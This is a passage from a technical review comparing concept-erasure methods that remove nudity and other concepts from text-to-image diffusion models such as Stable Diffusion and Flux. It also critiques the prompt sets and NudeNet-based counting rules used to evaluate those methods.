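| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 | 76.9 |

ESD-u generalises better to synonyms than UCE but damages the other classes, while MACE generalises well and preserves the other classes. MACE's lead over UCE is uneven, with UCE scoring only 64.1 on airplanes and 70.1 on trucks. On the other eight classes, MACE averaged 92.5 and UCE 90.1, and UCE was slightly ahead on cats.

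Tuning may account for some of MACE's lead. Lu and colleagues chose the preservation weight separately for each class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships, but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. A developer with a new target would first have to find a suitable weight, and the published scores don't measure how much work that takes or how much a poor choice would worsen the results.

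Synonyms are also a fairly easy test of generality. Wei and colleagues erased 79 kinds of object and prompted the models with long descriptions that never name the object, such as one of a loyal companion with a wagging tail. After erasure with MACE, a classifier found the object in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it, 9.5% with synonyms and 29.5% with long descriptions. The original model produced the object in 76.8% of images from long descriptions, so MACE still prevented more than half of these. UCE did slightly better on the long descriptions, at 26.2%. MACE's first stage removes traces of the target from words that appear next to its name. In a description without that name, the same words have different embeddings, so both this edit and the adapter may have little effect.

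### Four words for nudity

For nudity, Lu and colleagues erased four target words, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", with "a person wearing clothes" as the anchor. They trained each adapter for 120 updates instead of 50. They generated an image for every I2P prompt and ran NudeNet on the images with a confidence threshold of 0.6. The detector found 111 exposed body parts, counting feet and armpits, compared with 743 for the original model, 182 for UCE and 123 for ESD-u.

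That is a reduction of 85%, but it is only 12 fewer detections than ESD-u, with one image generated per prompt. ESD-u may also have been given fewer words to erase, since its recommended setting for nudity is a single word. The difference from UCE, which edits the same matrices, is clearer. Lu and colleagues' results therefore suggest that editing only cross-attention can remove about as much nudity as ESD-u does by retraining the other layers.

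The edit seems to have affected harmless prompts as well. MACE's CLIP score on COCO captions was 29.41, the lowest Lu and colleagues measured for any method. The original model scored 31.34 and ESD-u scored 30.21. MACE's FID was 13.42, slightly better than the original's. Lu and colleagues emphasise the FID and regard both scores as acceptable. For nudity, they set the preservation weight about 140 times lower than for celebrities and listed no specific concepts to preserve. A looser constraint like this would help the edit affect I2P prompts that contain none of the four words, but it would also make images match ordinary captions less closely.

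### What the attention loss requires

ESD and UCE need only words, but MACE also needs eight images of every target and a mask for each image, so a developer who wants to erase nudity first has to generate explicit pictures and segment them. In the instructions for their code, Lu and colleagues allow other segmentation tools but warn that results may suffer if the masks are imprecise or missing. It is less obvious which region a tool should mark for "erotic" than for an airplane, which has a clear outline. The same problem arises with an artist's style, which covers the whole canvas, although MACE had the best overall score in a test on 100 artists.

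The loss also depends on cross-attention maps, which makes MACE harder to transfer to models with a different design. *ScaleErasure* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt MACE to an autoregressive model that builds an image from coarse to fine scales. The FID rose to 120.3 and the CLIP score fell to 21.58, so the researchers left MACE out of their main comparison. This was a single adaptation by a team with a competing method, and a more careful one might do better. Lu and colleagues applied MACE to a diffusion model that generates an image in four steps, but they show only one erased celebrity and report no success rate.

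## Later methods: other training targets, fewer changed weights and newer models

ESD steers the model away from nudity without specifying what it should draw instead. Concept Ablation, another fine-tuning method from 2023, adds an anchor concept, usually a broader category, and trains the model to respond to the target concept as the original model responds to the anchor. In the notation used for ESD, with $a$ for the anchor prompt, the training target is in essence

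$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, a, t)$$

In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.2 for one entry of the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". Suppose it predicts 0.3 with "a clothed person". Concept Ablation then trains the model to predict 0.3 for "nudity", whereas ESD at strength 1 trains it to predict −0.1. The original model already draws complete pictures of clothed people from predictions like 0.3, so the erased model can learn to draw the same kind of picture for "nudity".

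Results for Concept Ablation on nudity vary widely. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, counted 838 exposed body parts in I2P images after applying it, compared with 743 for the original model. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found nudity in 1.06% of I2P images after applying it, compared with 17.80% for the original model. The two teams may have used different anchors or target words. If so, the method depends heavily on settings the developer has to choose.

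### Pairs of unsafe and safe images

Two methods from 2026 give the model a separate replacement for each image, whereas a text anchor describes only in general terms what should replace the target.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, call theirs PAIR. Stable Diffusion first generates images of the target, and a classifier discards those that don't show it. An image editor then dresses the person and leaves the pose and background alone. After removing pairs whose structure differs too much, the team trains on 1,000 of them. For each pair, it adds noise to the unsafe image and computes

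$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, r, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, u, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, r, t)\right]$$

where $u$ stands for the caption and picture of the unsafe version and $r$ for those of the safe one. An add-on called IP-Adapter lets the model take a picture as part of its prompt. This is ESD's formula with the safe version in place of the empty prompt. If the safe version gives 0.3 and the unsafe one 0.5, the target at strength 1 is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A second phase of training uses text alone, because users will type words and not supply pictures.

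With prompts from I2P, an image-safety model found nudity in 51.0% of the original model's images, 8.0% of ESD's and 2.7% of PAIR's. PAIR trains only 0.05% of the parameters. Its main purpose is to preserve the rest of the scene, but it barely improves on ESD in structural similarity to the original images, scoring 75.1 to ESD's 74.6, where 100 means identical. Human raters preferred PAIR, choosing its image as the best of four in 49.2% of cases, but they judged removal and preservation together.

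Kim and colleagues also replaced good pairs with bad ones, in which both images were the same or the safe and unsafe versions were swapped. With 250 bad pairs, nudity rose only from 2.7% to 3.3%, which they take as a sign of robustness. But when all 1,000 pairs were bad, the figure was still only 11.3%, so most of the erasure seems to come from the text rather than the edited images.

VisualErase relies on its pairs more directly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, argue that most methods change only which pictures the model associates with which words, and leave intact its ability to turn a half-formed nude into a finished one. Their training target doesn't use the original model's predictions at all. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the unsafe image and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of its clothed counterpart. Adding noise $\epsilon$ to the first gives $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}}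 + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the known proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The noise prediction that would turn this latent into the clothed image is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

For example, let one entry be 1.0 in the unsafe image and 0.4 in the clothed one, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise of 0.5. The noisy entry is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. A model that predicts 1.3 removes 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 from the noisy entry, which leaves 0.32. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.4, the clothed image's value.

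VisualErase trains the model's predictions both with and without a prompt towards this target. Hong and colleagues had criticised ESD for letting the prediction without a prompt drift. VisualErase changes that prediction deliberately, and limits the damage with a third loss term that keeps the model's predictions for the clothed images close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of each part in an experiment on Van Gogh's style. They used a probe called TINA+, which checks whether a model can still generate the target without any text. When they trained only the prediction with a prompt, the probe succeeded in 66% of cases. Training both predictions reduced this to zero but worsened FID to 22.0. Adding the third term lowered FID to 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0, and the probe still failed every time.

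For nudity, the team used 109 pairs and 5,000 updates. The probe recovered nudity in 42.4% of cases with the original model, 39.0% with ESD, 43.2% with MACE and none with VisualErase. If these figures hold up, ESD and MACE barely reduced the model's underlying ability to generate nudity. However, largely the same team developed the probe and VisualErase, and a method tends to do well on the weakness its inventors had in mind. Some VisualErase images also contain a blur or censor-like texture instead of clothing, which hides the nudity but doesn't look natural.

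### One word is too narrow

Both paired methods still need someone to decide which unsafe images to collect. Two other methods from 2026 try to cover more of a broad concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps ESD's formula but changes its inputs. A language model writes many descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". Each training update uses a random weighted average of their embeddings, so that the erasure also covers wordings between the listed ones. Reference images, encoded at three sizes, help the model distinguish the target from things that look similar.

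In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) erase concepts without changing the model's weights. They generate images with and without the concept, group the differences into clusters, and learn a text embedding for each cluster. During generation, the sampler finds the embedding most similar to the user's prompt and steers away from it if the similarity is high enough. In I2P's sexual category, the Q16 classifier flagged 1.7% of images, down from 54.5%.

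### Changing fewer weights

The choice of which weights to train affects erasure even when the training target stays the same. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention to erase Van Gogh, their probe still succeeded in 46% of cases. Training self-attention alone reduced this to zero, but a red-team prompt search succeeded in 6% of cases. When they trained both kinds of attention, neither test succeeded. This fits the earlier finding that cross-attention contributes to an object only when the prompt names it.

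SalUn uses the gradient of the erasure loss to find the weights that affect it most, and trains only those. This is meant to spare the weights that other concepts depend on, but the same weight can matter for both nudity and other concepts. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity test, no prompt-based attack succeeded against SalUn, but FID rose from 14.0 to 31.1. VisualErase selects weights in a similar way for nudity, training the top 10% outside cross-attention, and its FID was 15.5. The two methods differ in more than their training targets, but the comparison suggests that selecting weights by gradient is not enough to protect other images.

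ConceptPrune removes neurons tied to the target concept instead of retraining them. SPM keeps every original weight and adds a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which a developer can switch on or off. A separate loss term limits the adapter's effect on concepts distant from the target. In Kim and colleagues' test, SPM preserved the structure of images best, with a score of 80.7, but it left nudity in 25% of them. They point out that the high score means little when so much of the target remains, since a model that changed nothing would score 100.

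### Editing the text encoder

Lee and colleagues change the first block of the text encoder and leave the U-Net as it is. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as an artist's style to that block, and a method called Diff-QuickFix edits it with a closed-form formula. Diff-QuickFix works for styles and objects but less well for nudity. On a subset of I2P, it reduced the share of nude images from 24.8% to 7.1%, while the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. When Lee and colleagues pushed the block's output towards random vectors, only 0.75% of images contained nudity, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187.

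Their explanation is that the first block represents basic features that many concepts share. The last block combines these features into a meaning, so their method, HiRM, sets its goal there but still changes only the first block's weights. For a prompt that contains the target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i - c\,r_i\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the last block's output for token $i$, $r_i$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ sets how long the vector should be, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Training passes the error back through the frozen blocks to the first one.

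A second version replaces the random vector with a meaningful one. For a style, this can be the representation of "painting". Nudity has no obvious broader category, so the method computes the difference between the representations of prompts that mention it and matching prompts that don't, then subtracts this difference from the representation of a nudity prompt.

The second version reduced nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.66%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.306. Training it takes 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 16.3 GB for ESD. But the U-Net can still generate everything it could before, so the erasure lasts only while the edited encoder is in place. Lee and colleagues therefore intend it for services in which the provider controls the model.

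### Switching off internal features

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to edit what a prompt's vectors contain without retraining the encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable. Tian and colleagues insert one into the text encoder. For a token's vector $e$, it computes

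$$s = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, and the matching entry of $s$ is the amount of that feature.

To erase nudity, the method first collects the features that are most active for "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Many of them also serve harmless concepts such as "person", which, like "nudity", involves the human body. The method therefore discards every feature that is also active for a list of concepts to preserve. When a prompt arrives, it scales down the remaining features and rebuilds the vector.

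Reconstructing a vector always introduces a small error, even for a harmless prompt. The method therefore compares each vector with its reconstruction and uses a threshold on the difference to decide whether the target concept is present. If it is absent, the method keeps the original vector. A developer can erase another concept just by selecting its features, if the autoencoder has learned suitable ones.

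This worked very precisely on celebrities. After Tian and colleagues erased 50 of them, the FID between the original and erased models' images for 10,000 real user prompts was 0.91, compared with 11.10 for MACE. For nudity, NudeNet found 18 exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 111 for MACE. It labelled ten of the 18 as male genitalia, but it often gives that label wrongly, and it found only seven in the original model's images. Erasing nudity lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.02 to 30.42, whereas erasing celebrities had not changed it. Separating nudity from harmless text is evidently harder than separating one name from another, perhaps because ordinary captions mention bodies far more often than they mention particular actors.

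### Training against hard prompts

The methods above mostly train on prompts that name the target plainly. AdvUnlearn aims to keep the target erased even when a user words a request in an unexpected way. It uses adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for prompts that still produce the target and trains the model to respond safely to them. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, which gave the best resistance to such prompts in its experiments.

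AdvUnlearn largely resists attack. When Tian and colleagues tested it with the red-teaming tool UnlearnDiff, the attack succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 67% for MACE and 76% for ESD. The rate was 13% for their own autoencoder method, which uses no adversarial training.

Training this way takes longer because the program has to find hard prompts before it can train on them. Xiang and colleagues timed a related method, STEREO, which also alternates between searching and erasing. STEREO took 30.0 minutes to remove Van Gogh's style on one H100 processor, while VisualErase, which needs no search, took 14.2 minutes.

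AdvUnlearn also reduces image quality. In the same team's nudity test, it worsened FID from 14.0 to 15.4 and lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 24.1, about as low as MACE's. The damage becomes severe with many targets. When Tian and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase 50 celebrities, a face classifier recognised only 2.8% of the images of people the model should have retained, and the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.0 to 18.3. Adversarial training may cause the encoder to treat an ever wider range of wordings as unsafe, which would leave few safe ones when there are 50 targets.

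This robustness also applies only to text prompts. The text-free probe still recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn in 44.9% of cases, about as often as from the original model. This is expected because AdvUnlearn does not change the U-Net.

### What changes in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

Almost all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, differ from it in three ways that matter for concept erasure.

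Newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer that treats small patches of the latent and the tokens of the prompt as one sequence. The transformer has no separate cross-attention layers, which were the obvious place for ESD-x, UCE and MACE to edit. UCE also relies on a token's key and value staying the same throughout generation. In the transformer, the text vectors exchange information with the image from block to block, so a token no longer has a fixed key and value to rewrite.

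The second change is in the text encoders. Flux uses T5, a language model, alongside CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses T5 with two versions of CLIP. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that it is harder to tell from the similarity of T5 embeddings which concepts are unrelated to the target. The method uses a language model to choose the concepts to preserve instead.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use flow matching and predict a velocity instead of the noise. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) therefore consider ESD, which relies on a fixed noise schedule, incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and colleagues also left ESD out of their tests on Flux.

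"Incompatible" is too strong, though. With flow matching along a straight line, the noisy latent is $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean latent, and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x$. It follows that $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$. Substituting this for every noise prediction in ESD's formula makes $z_t$ and the factor $(1-t)$ cancel, which leaves

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[v_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

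This is the velocity version of the formula that Ziv and Sharif use. ESD's original code won't run on these models, and a developer has to choose again which layers to train, but the training target still applies.

### EraseAnything and its rivals

EraseAnything, the first method designed for Flux, uses this target. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), the method trains LoRA adapters with two erasure losses: the velocity version of ESD's loss and a penalty on the attention that the erased concept's tokens receive. A second level of optimisation protects other concepts, using a contrastive loss that compares the erased concept with unrelated ones.

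The successor, EraseAnything++, extends the method to video and adds a rule for conflicts between erasing and preserving. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the preservation loss. Training normally follows $g_e$. If that would increase the preservation loss faster than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows, it follows

$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-g_p \cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}$$

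For example, if $g_e = (1, 0)$, $g_p = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and the tolerance is 0.1, following $g_e$ alone would worsen preservation at a rate of 0.6. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = (0.7, 0.4)$, which worsens preservation at a rate of 0.1, the most the tolerance allows, and reduces the rate of erasure from 1 to 0.7. With a tolerance of zero, training could stall whenever the two gradients point in opposite directions. Computing both gradients would double the computation for each update, so Fan and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one pass.

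They argue that older methods generalise poorly to Flux, showing images from adapted versions of ESD and Concept Ablation. Lee and colleagues tested such adaptations alongside the original EraseAnything and got different results. For ESD and Concept Ablation, they trained the same parts of the model that EraseAnything trains. The table gives the percentage of images with nudity on two red-team prompt sets and I2P, and the CLIP score on COCO captions.

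| Method on Flux.1-dev | Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4 | 25.4 | 4.5 | 0.308 |
| UCE | 65.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 41.1 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.307 |
| HiRM, random vectors | 37.9 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 0.308 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.302 |

Concept Ablation, the simplest of the fine-tuning methods, removed the most nudity on all three sets but had a slightly lower CLIP score. EraseAnything came second. Only one team made this comparison, and EraseAnything might do better with other settings, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Flux needs an entirely new approach. UCE removed the least nudity on Ring-A-Bell, perhaps because it was built around cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that UCE on Flux suppressed most of the objects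 they tested but left traces of harder ones, such as churches and gas pumps.

Flux's nudity rate on I2P was 4.5% in the same team's tests, compared with 17.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Users wrote the I2P prompts for older models, so a low score on Flux is weak evidence that a method erases nudity well.

Lee and colleagues applied HiRM to Flux without any training on that model, by replacing its CLIP encoder with the one they had edited for Stable Diffusion. They report a reduction in nudity of nearly 50%, which fits the Ring-A-Bell result, but the reduction on I2P was 28%. Flux also receives the prompt through its unedited T5 encoder, which probably explains much of the remaining nudity. Adding the edited CLIP encoder to EraseAnything worked better than either alone, reducing nudity to 3.2% on Ring-A-Bell and 1.6% on I2P, while the CLIP score stayed at 0.305.

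*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) requires no training. It takes the difference between the velocities for the target concept and a safe anchor, and corrects the velocity for the user's prompt only where it points towards the target. This selectivity has the same purpose as Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward to maximise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses distillation to erase several concepts from one flow-matching model.

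## The prompts used to test nudity erasure

Most of the nudity results so far come from I2P or from red-team prompt sets. The meaning of such a result depends largely on the prompts, because a test can only reveal failures on the prompts it includes.

### Where the I2P prompts come from

Schramowski and colleagues first tried RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Its toxic prompts led Stable Diffusion to generate about as many flagged images as I2P later did. But many of the images contained little besides random letters, because the prompts described nothing visible. The researchers therefore looked for prompts that people had written to generate images.

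They chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each category they wrote one to four search terms, such as "bullying", "theft" and "nudity". They give the total as 26, though their published list has 25. They searched for each term on Lexica, a site that stores prompts from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server and the resulting images, and collected the prompts behind the first 250 images. This could yield at most 6,500 prompts, and 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates. They did this in September and October 2022, within weeks of the model's release.

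Lexica uses CLIP to compare a search term with the stored images and ignores the wording of the prompts. A prompt is therefore in I2P because an image made from it matched a search term such as "nudity" or "theft". Some I2P prompts clearly ask for explicit material, but others don't mention it.

The category labels are rough for the same reason. A prompt is in the sexual category if a search for one of four terms returned it, so the category can hold at most 1,000 prompts. Some of these may not produce sexual images, and prompts in other categories may.

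Each entry also stores a seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), the guidance scale and the image size. Researchers can therefore give the original and the erased model the same starting noise, so any difference between the two images comes from the erasure. For each prompt, the dataset also records how many of ten test images NudeNet classified as explicit, and marks the prompt as "hard" if at least half of the ten were inappropriate.

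### Polite prompts and nude pictures

Schramowski and colleagues scored every prompt with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Only 1.5% of the prompts, or about 70, counted as toxic. The scores were only weakly related to how often a prompt produced inappropriate images, so blocking bad words would prevent few of those images.

A prompt with a low toxicity score can still ask for nudity, because Perspective API is meant to detect abusive comments, and a polite request for a nude painting isn't abusive. Only some of I2P's prompts therefore test for unrequested nudity, and the toxicity scores can't be used to identify them.

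Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had people look at the pictures. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".) They had found significant inconsistencies in I2P's own labels. Besides I2P, they used three smaller sets from an earlier study of unsafe image generation:

- **4chan** has 500 sentences from the anonymous image board of that name. They are short, about eight tokens on average, and every one has a toxicity score above 0.8.
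- **Lexica** has 404 prompts from the same site as I2P. The search terms came from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E.
- **Template** has 30 prompts, which consist of one fixed sentence with 30 different phrases inserted.

The team generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three annotators labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror, and the majority decided each label. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

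| Set | Prompts | Images | Highly toxic prompts | Images with nudity | Number of nude images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 4,703 | 1.5% | 15.5% | 730 |
| 4chan | 500 | 1,500 | 100% | 15.0% | 225 |
| Lexica | 404 | 1,212 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 167 |
| Template | 30 | 600 | 10.5% | 27.3% | 164 |

The 4chan sentences, all highly toxic, produced nudity about as often as the mostly inoffensive I2P prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that many 4chan posts express an opinion or contain too little visual detail to produce an unsafe image. The Template prompts produced the most nudity, but all 600 images come from 30 wordings, so a method that happens to suppress two or three of the inserted phrases could improve its score considerably.

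### A test on 730 images

The figure for I2P means that about 730 of the 4,703 images contain nudity before erasure, and how much nudity a method appears to remove depends on these. The other 3,970 or so contain none, so an erased model can't improve on them, though it could add nudity to them.

One percentage point of the erasure proportion corresponds to about seven images. If a method leaves 10% of the nude images, the margin of error is about two percentage points in either direction, assuming the images are independent. When each method generates only one image per prompt, a gap of one or two points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one erases more nudity than the other.

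I2P also covers content other than nudity. The annotators found horror in 20.7% of its images, more than the share with nudity, and violence in 10.1%. A score for inappropriate images across the whole set therefore depends mostly on this other content.

### The whole set, one category or 142 prompts

Researchers use different sets of I2P prompts and count different things in the images. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) counts the unsafe images generated from all 4,703 prompts. *VCE* (2025), which concerns autoregressive models, and *TEA* (2026) use the same prompts but count exposed body parts. Schramowski and colleagues also report the sexual category separately. Novello and Tonello used 142 prompts, which they describe as the ones related to nudity.

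The table shows how much these choices matter even before any erasure. All rows are for version 1.4 except the last, which is for version 1.5. The 17% figure comes from Gandikota and colleagues.

| Part of I2P | What counts | Original model's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,703 prompts | Images that Q16 or NudeNet flags as inappropriate | 39% |
| Sexual category | Images that Q16 or NudeNet flags as inappropriate | 35% |
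| All 4,703 prompts | Images with body parts that NudeNet labels as exposed | 17% |
| All 4,703 prompts | Images in which most annotators saw nudity | 15.5% |
| 142 prompts | Images that NudeNet classifies as nude | 66.9% |

The same nudity rate can represent different reductions on different prompt sets. If one paper reported nudity in 3% of images on the whole set and another reported 3% on the 142 prompts, the first model would have reduced the number of nude images from about 730 to about 141, or by 81%, and the second from 95 to about four, or by 96%.

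Converting both results to erasure proportions removes the difference in starting rates, but the prompts still differ. Two thirds of the prompts in the small set produced nudity with the original model, so the set probably leaves out most prompts that produce it only occasionally. An edit that works on prompts that often produce nudity might still fail on these.

The smaller set also makes the results less precise, since each image changes the rate by more than a percentage point. Novello and Tonello say that their main results are averages over three random seeds, but every rate they report for the 142 prompts corresponds to a whole number of images, which would be unlikely for averages. The rates more likely come from one image per prompt, in which case the 2.8% for SPACE's strong setting is four images.

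Results can differ even with the same prompts and seeds, because a seed fixes only the starting noise. The image also depends on the sampling procedure and the number of steps. Chen and colleagues used 40 steps, whereas many others use 50. Such differences may help explain why Gong and colleagues found 646 exposed body parts with the original model and Lu and colleagues found 743.

*Six-CD* (2024) introduced a dataset and metric because the field lacked a systematic benchmark, but the papers from 2026 still use I2P in different ways. One of them, *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure*, wrongly lists "minors" among I2P's categories. A good score on I2P is not evidence about how a method handles images of children.

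### Explicit and implicit prompts

An explicit prompt states the unsafe content, while an implicit prompt leads to it without stating it. An edit to the word "nudity" is more likely to work on explicit prompts, but it is difficult to decide which prompts are explicit and which are implicit.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the toxicity score in *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, an earlier version of the same benchmark. They call a prompt explicit if it scores at least 0.5 and produces an unsafe image, and implicit if it scores lower but still produces one. Explicit prompts account for 0.7% of the I2P images and implicit prompts for 43.2%. These figures cover hateful and political images as well as nudity, violence and horror.

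About 48% of the highly toxic prompts in I2P produced an unsafe image, compared with 44% of the rest, which suggests that a prompt's toxicity has little effect on whether the image is unsafe. But the definition of "implicit" also covers mildly worded requests for nudes, so the less toxic group mixes requested and unrequested nudity.

It also makes the two kinds of prompt hard to compare. The percentages imply that explicit prompts produced about 460 unsafe images across all four sets, 375 of them from the 4chan set. That set has no implicit prompts, because its creators selected only highly toxic sentences. Nine of the 14 method variants in the benchmark removed a smaller share of the unsafe images from implicit prompts than from explicit ones, but this could be because short, crude sentences differ from long descriptions of artworks in many ways besides explicitness.

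*ForceForget* (2026) uses a narrower meaning that fits nudity better. Some artists mostly painted the human body, so a prompt that names them can produce a nude without containing any sexual word. To measure how well a method handles such cases, someone would have to read the prompts and sort them by whether they ask for nudity, because a toxicity score can't replace that work.

### What a success rate on a red-team set means

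Unlike I2P, whose prompts were written by people for their own purposes, a red-team prompt set contains prompts that researchers chose or optimised to test whether a model can still produce nudity. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes four such sets as established: Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk (called UnlearnDiff in earlier sections).

Novello and Tonello used 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts, while Chen and colleagues used 150 for nudity and generated ten images per prompt. MMA-Diffusion provides three sets of 1,000 prompts, one of openly explicit requests and two of adversarial prompts. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have no fixed number of prompts, because they are also search tools that researchers can rerun on each erased model.

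The success rate is the share of attempts that produce an image in which a detector finds nudity, so a high rate means the erasure failed. If each prompt gets several images, the rate also depends on whether a paper counts each image separately or counts a prompt as successful if any of its images shows nudity. The second method gives an equal or higher rate.

An erased model's nudity rate is hard to interpret without the original model's rate on the same prompts. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced nudity for 98.2% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 55.3% of MMA-Diffusion's explicit ones. If an erased model produces nudity for 50% of each set, the erasure has removed about half the nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts but only about a tenth on MMA-Diffusion's.

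A high success rate shows that the model can still draw the target. A low rate is weaker evidence that it can't, because prompts that weren't tried might still work. This is a particular problem with a fixed list, which researchers may have prepared against a different model. Searching for new prompts on each erased model is a harder test, though the result still depends on how long the search runs and how well it works.

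Results on I2P don't predict results on red-team sets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a negative prompt removed 83% of the sexually explicit images on the four ordinary sets but only 6% on Ring-A-Bell. The 83% may matter more to a service that wants to avoid showing its users unexpected nudity, but a developer who expects deliberate misuse has to consider the 6%.

### What the prompts leave out

None of these sets measures how often nudity appears in everyday use. The I2P prompts come from the top results of searches for inappropriate images, so the 15.5% can't be the everyday rate. A random sample of real user prompts would give a better estimate. It could be drawn from DiffusionDB, which *ForceForget* uses. DiffusionDB is a large collection of user prompts, with scores for how likely each prompt and its image are to be unsafe.

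Generating one image per prompt also tends to miss rare failures. If a prompt produces nudity once in 20 attempts on average, it will pass a single-image test 95% of the time, but a user who generates 20 images from it has a 64% chance of getting at least one that contains nudity. Schramowski and colleagues reduced this problem by generating ten images per prompt, but most later papers that use the whole set generate only one.

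A model's score on text prompts, such as those in I2P or Ring-A-Bell, also doesn't show how it would do when used in other ways. Stable Diffusion can start from a picture that the user supplies, adding noise to it and then denoising it. An edit that changes only the response to words may have little effect if that picture already shows a naked body. *ForceForget* tests this by generating 4,000 images from nude starting pictures, five from each, and another 500 from a starting picture without nudity.

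I2P's prompts also come only from people who were trying out Stable Diffusion in 2022, and were all collected with English search terms. Schramowski and colleagues warn that newer generators may raise problems that the set doesn't cover. Some other models, such as Flux, produce too little nudity from I2P prompts for a useful test. In Novello and Tonello's I2P test of Stable Diffusion XL, NudeNet found exposed female breasts 24 times in the original model's images but exposed genitals only once. One detection is too few to show whether a method removes genital nudity from that model.

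## Counting nudity: detectors, thresholds and what counts as nude

A single run on I2P produces 4,703 images, too many to check by eye for every method, so most papers use NudeNet to count the nude ones. For each body part it finds, NudeNet returns a bounding box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers then need a rule for deciding from these detections whether the whole image counts as nude, and their rules differ a good deal.

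### Threshold, classes and unit

The threshold is the minimum confidence a detection needs to count. The usual values are 0.45 and 0.6, so a possible breast with a score of 0.5 counts as nudity only in papers that use the lower value. A lower threshold catches more real nudity but also lets in more false detections. Kil and colleagues raised it to 0.8 to reduce false detections.

Papers also differ in which labels they count as nudity. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed body part. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) counts only female breasts and the buttocks, genitals and anus of either sex. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) adds male breasts to that list in most of its tests. The table compares some of the rules.

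| Paper | Threshold | Exposed parts that count |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.45 | Any body part |
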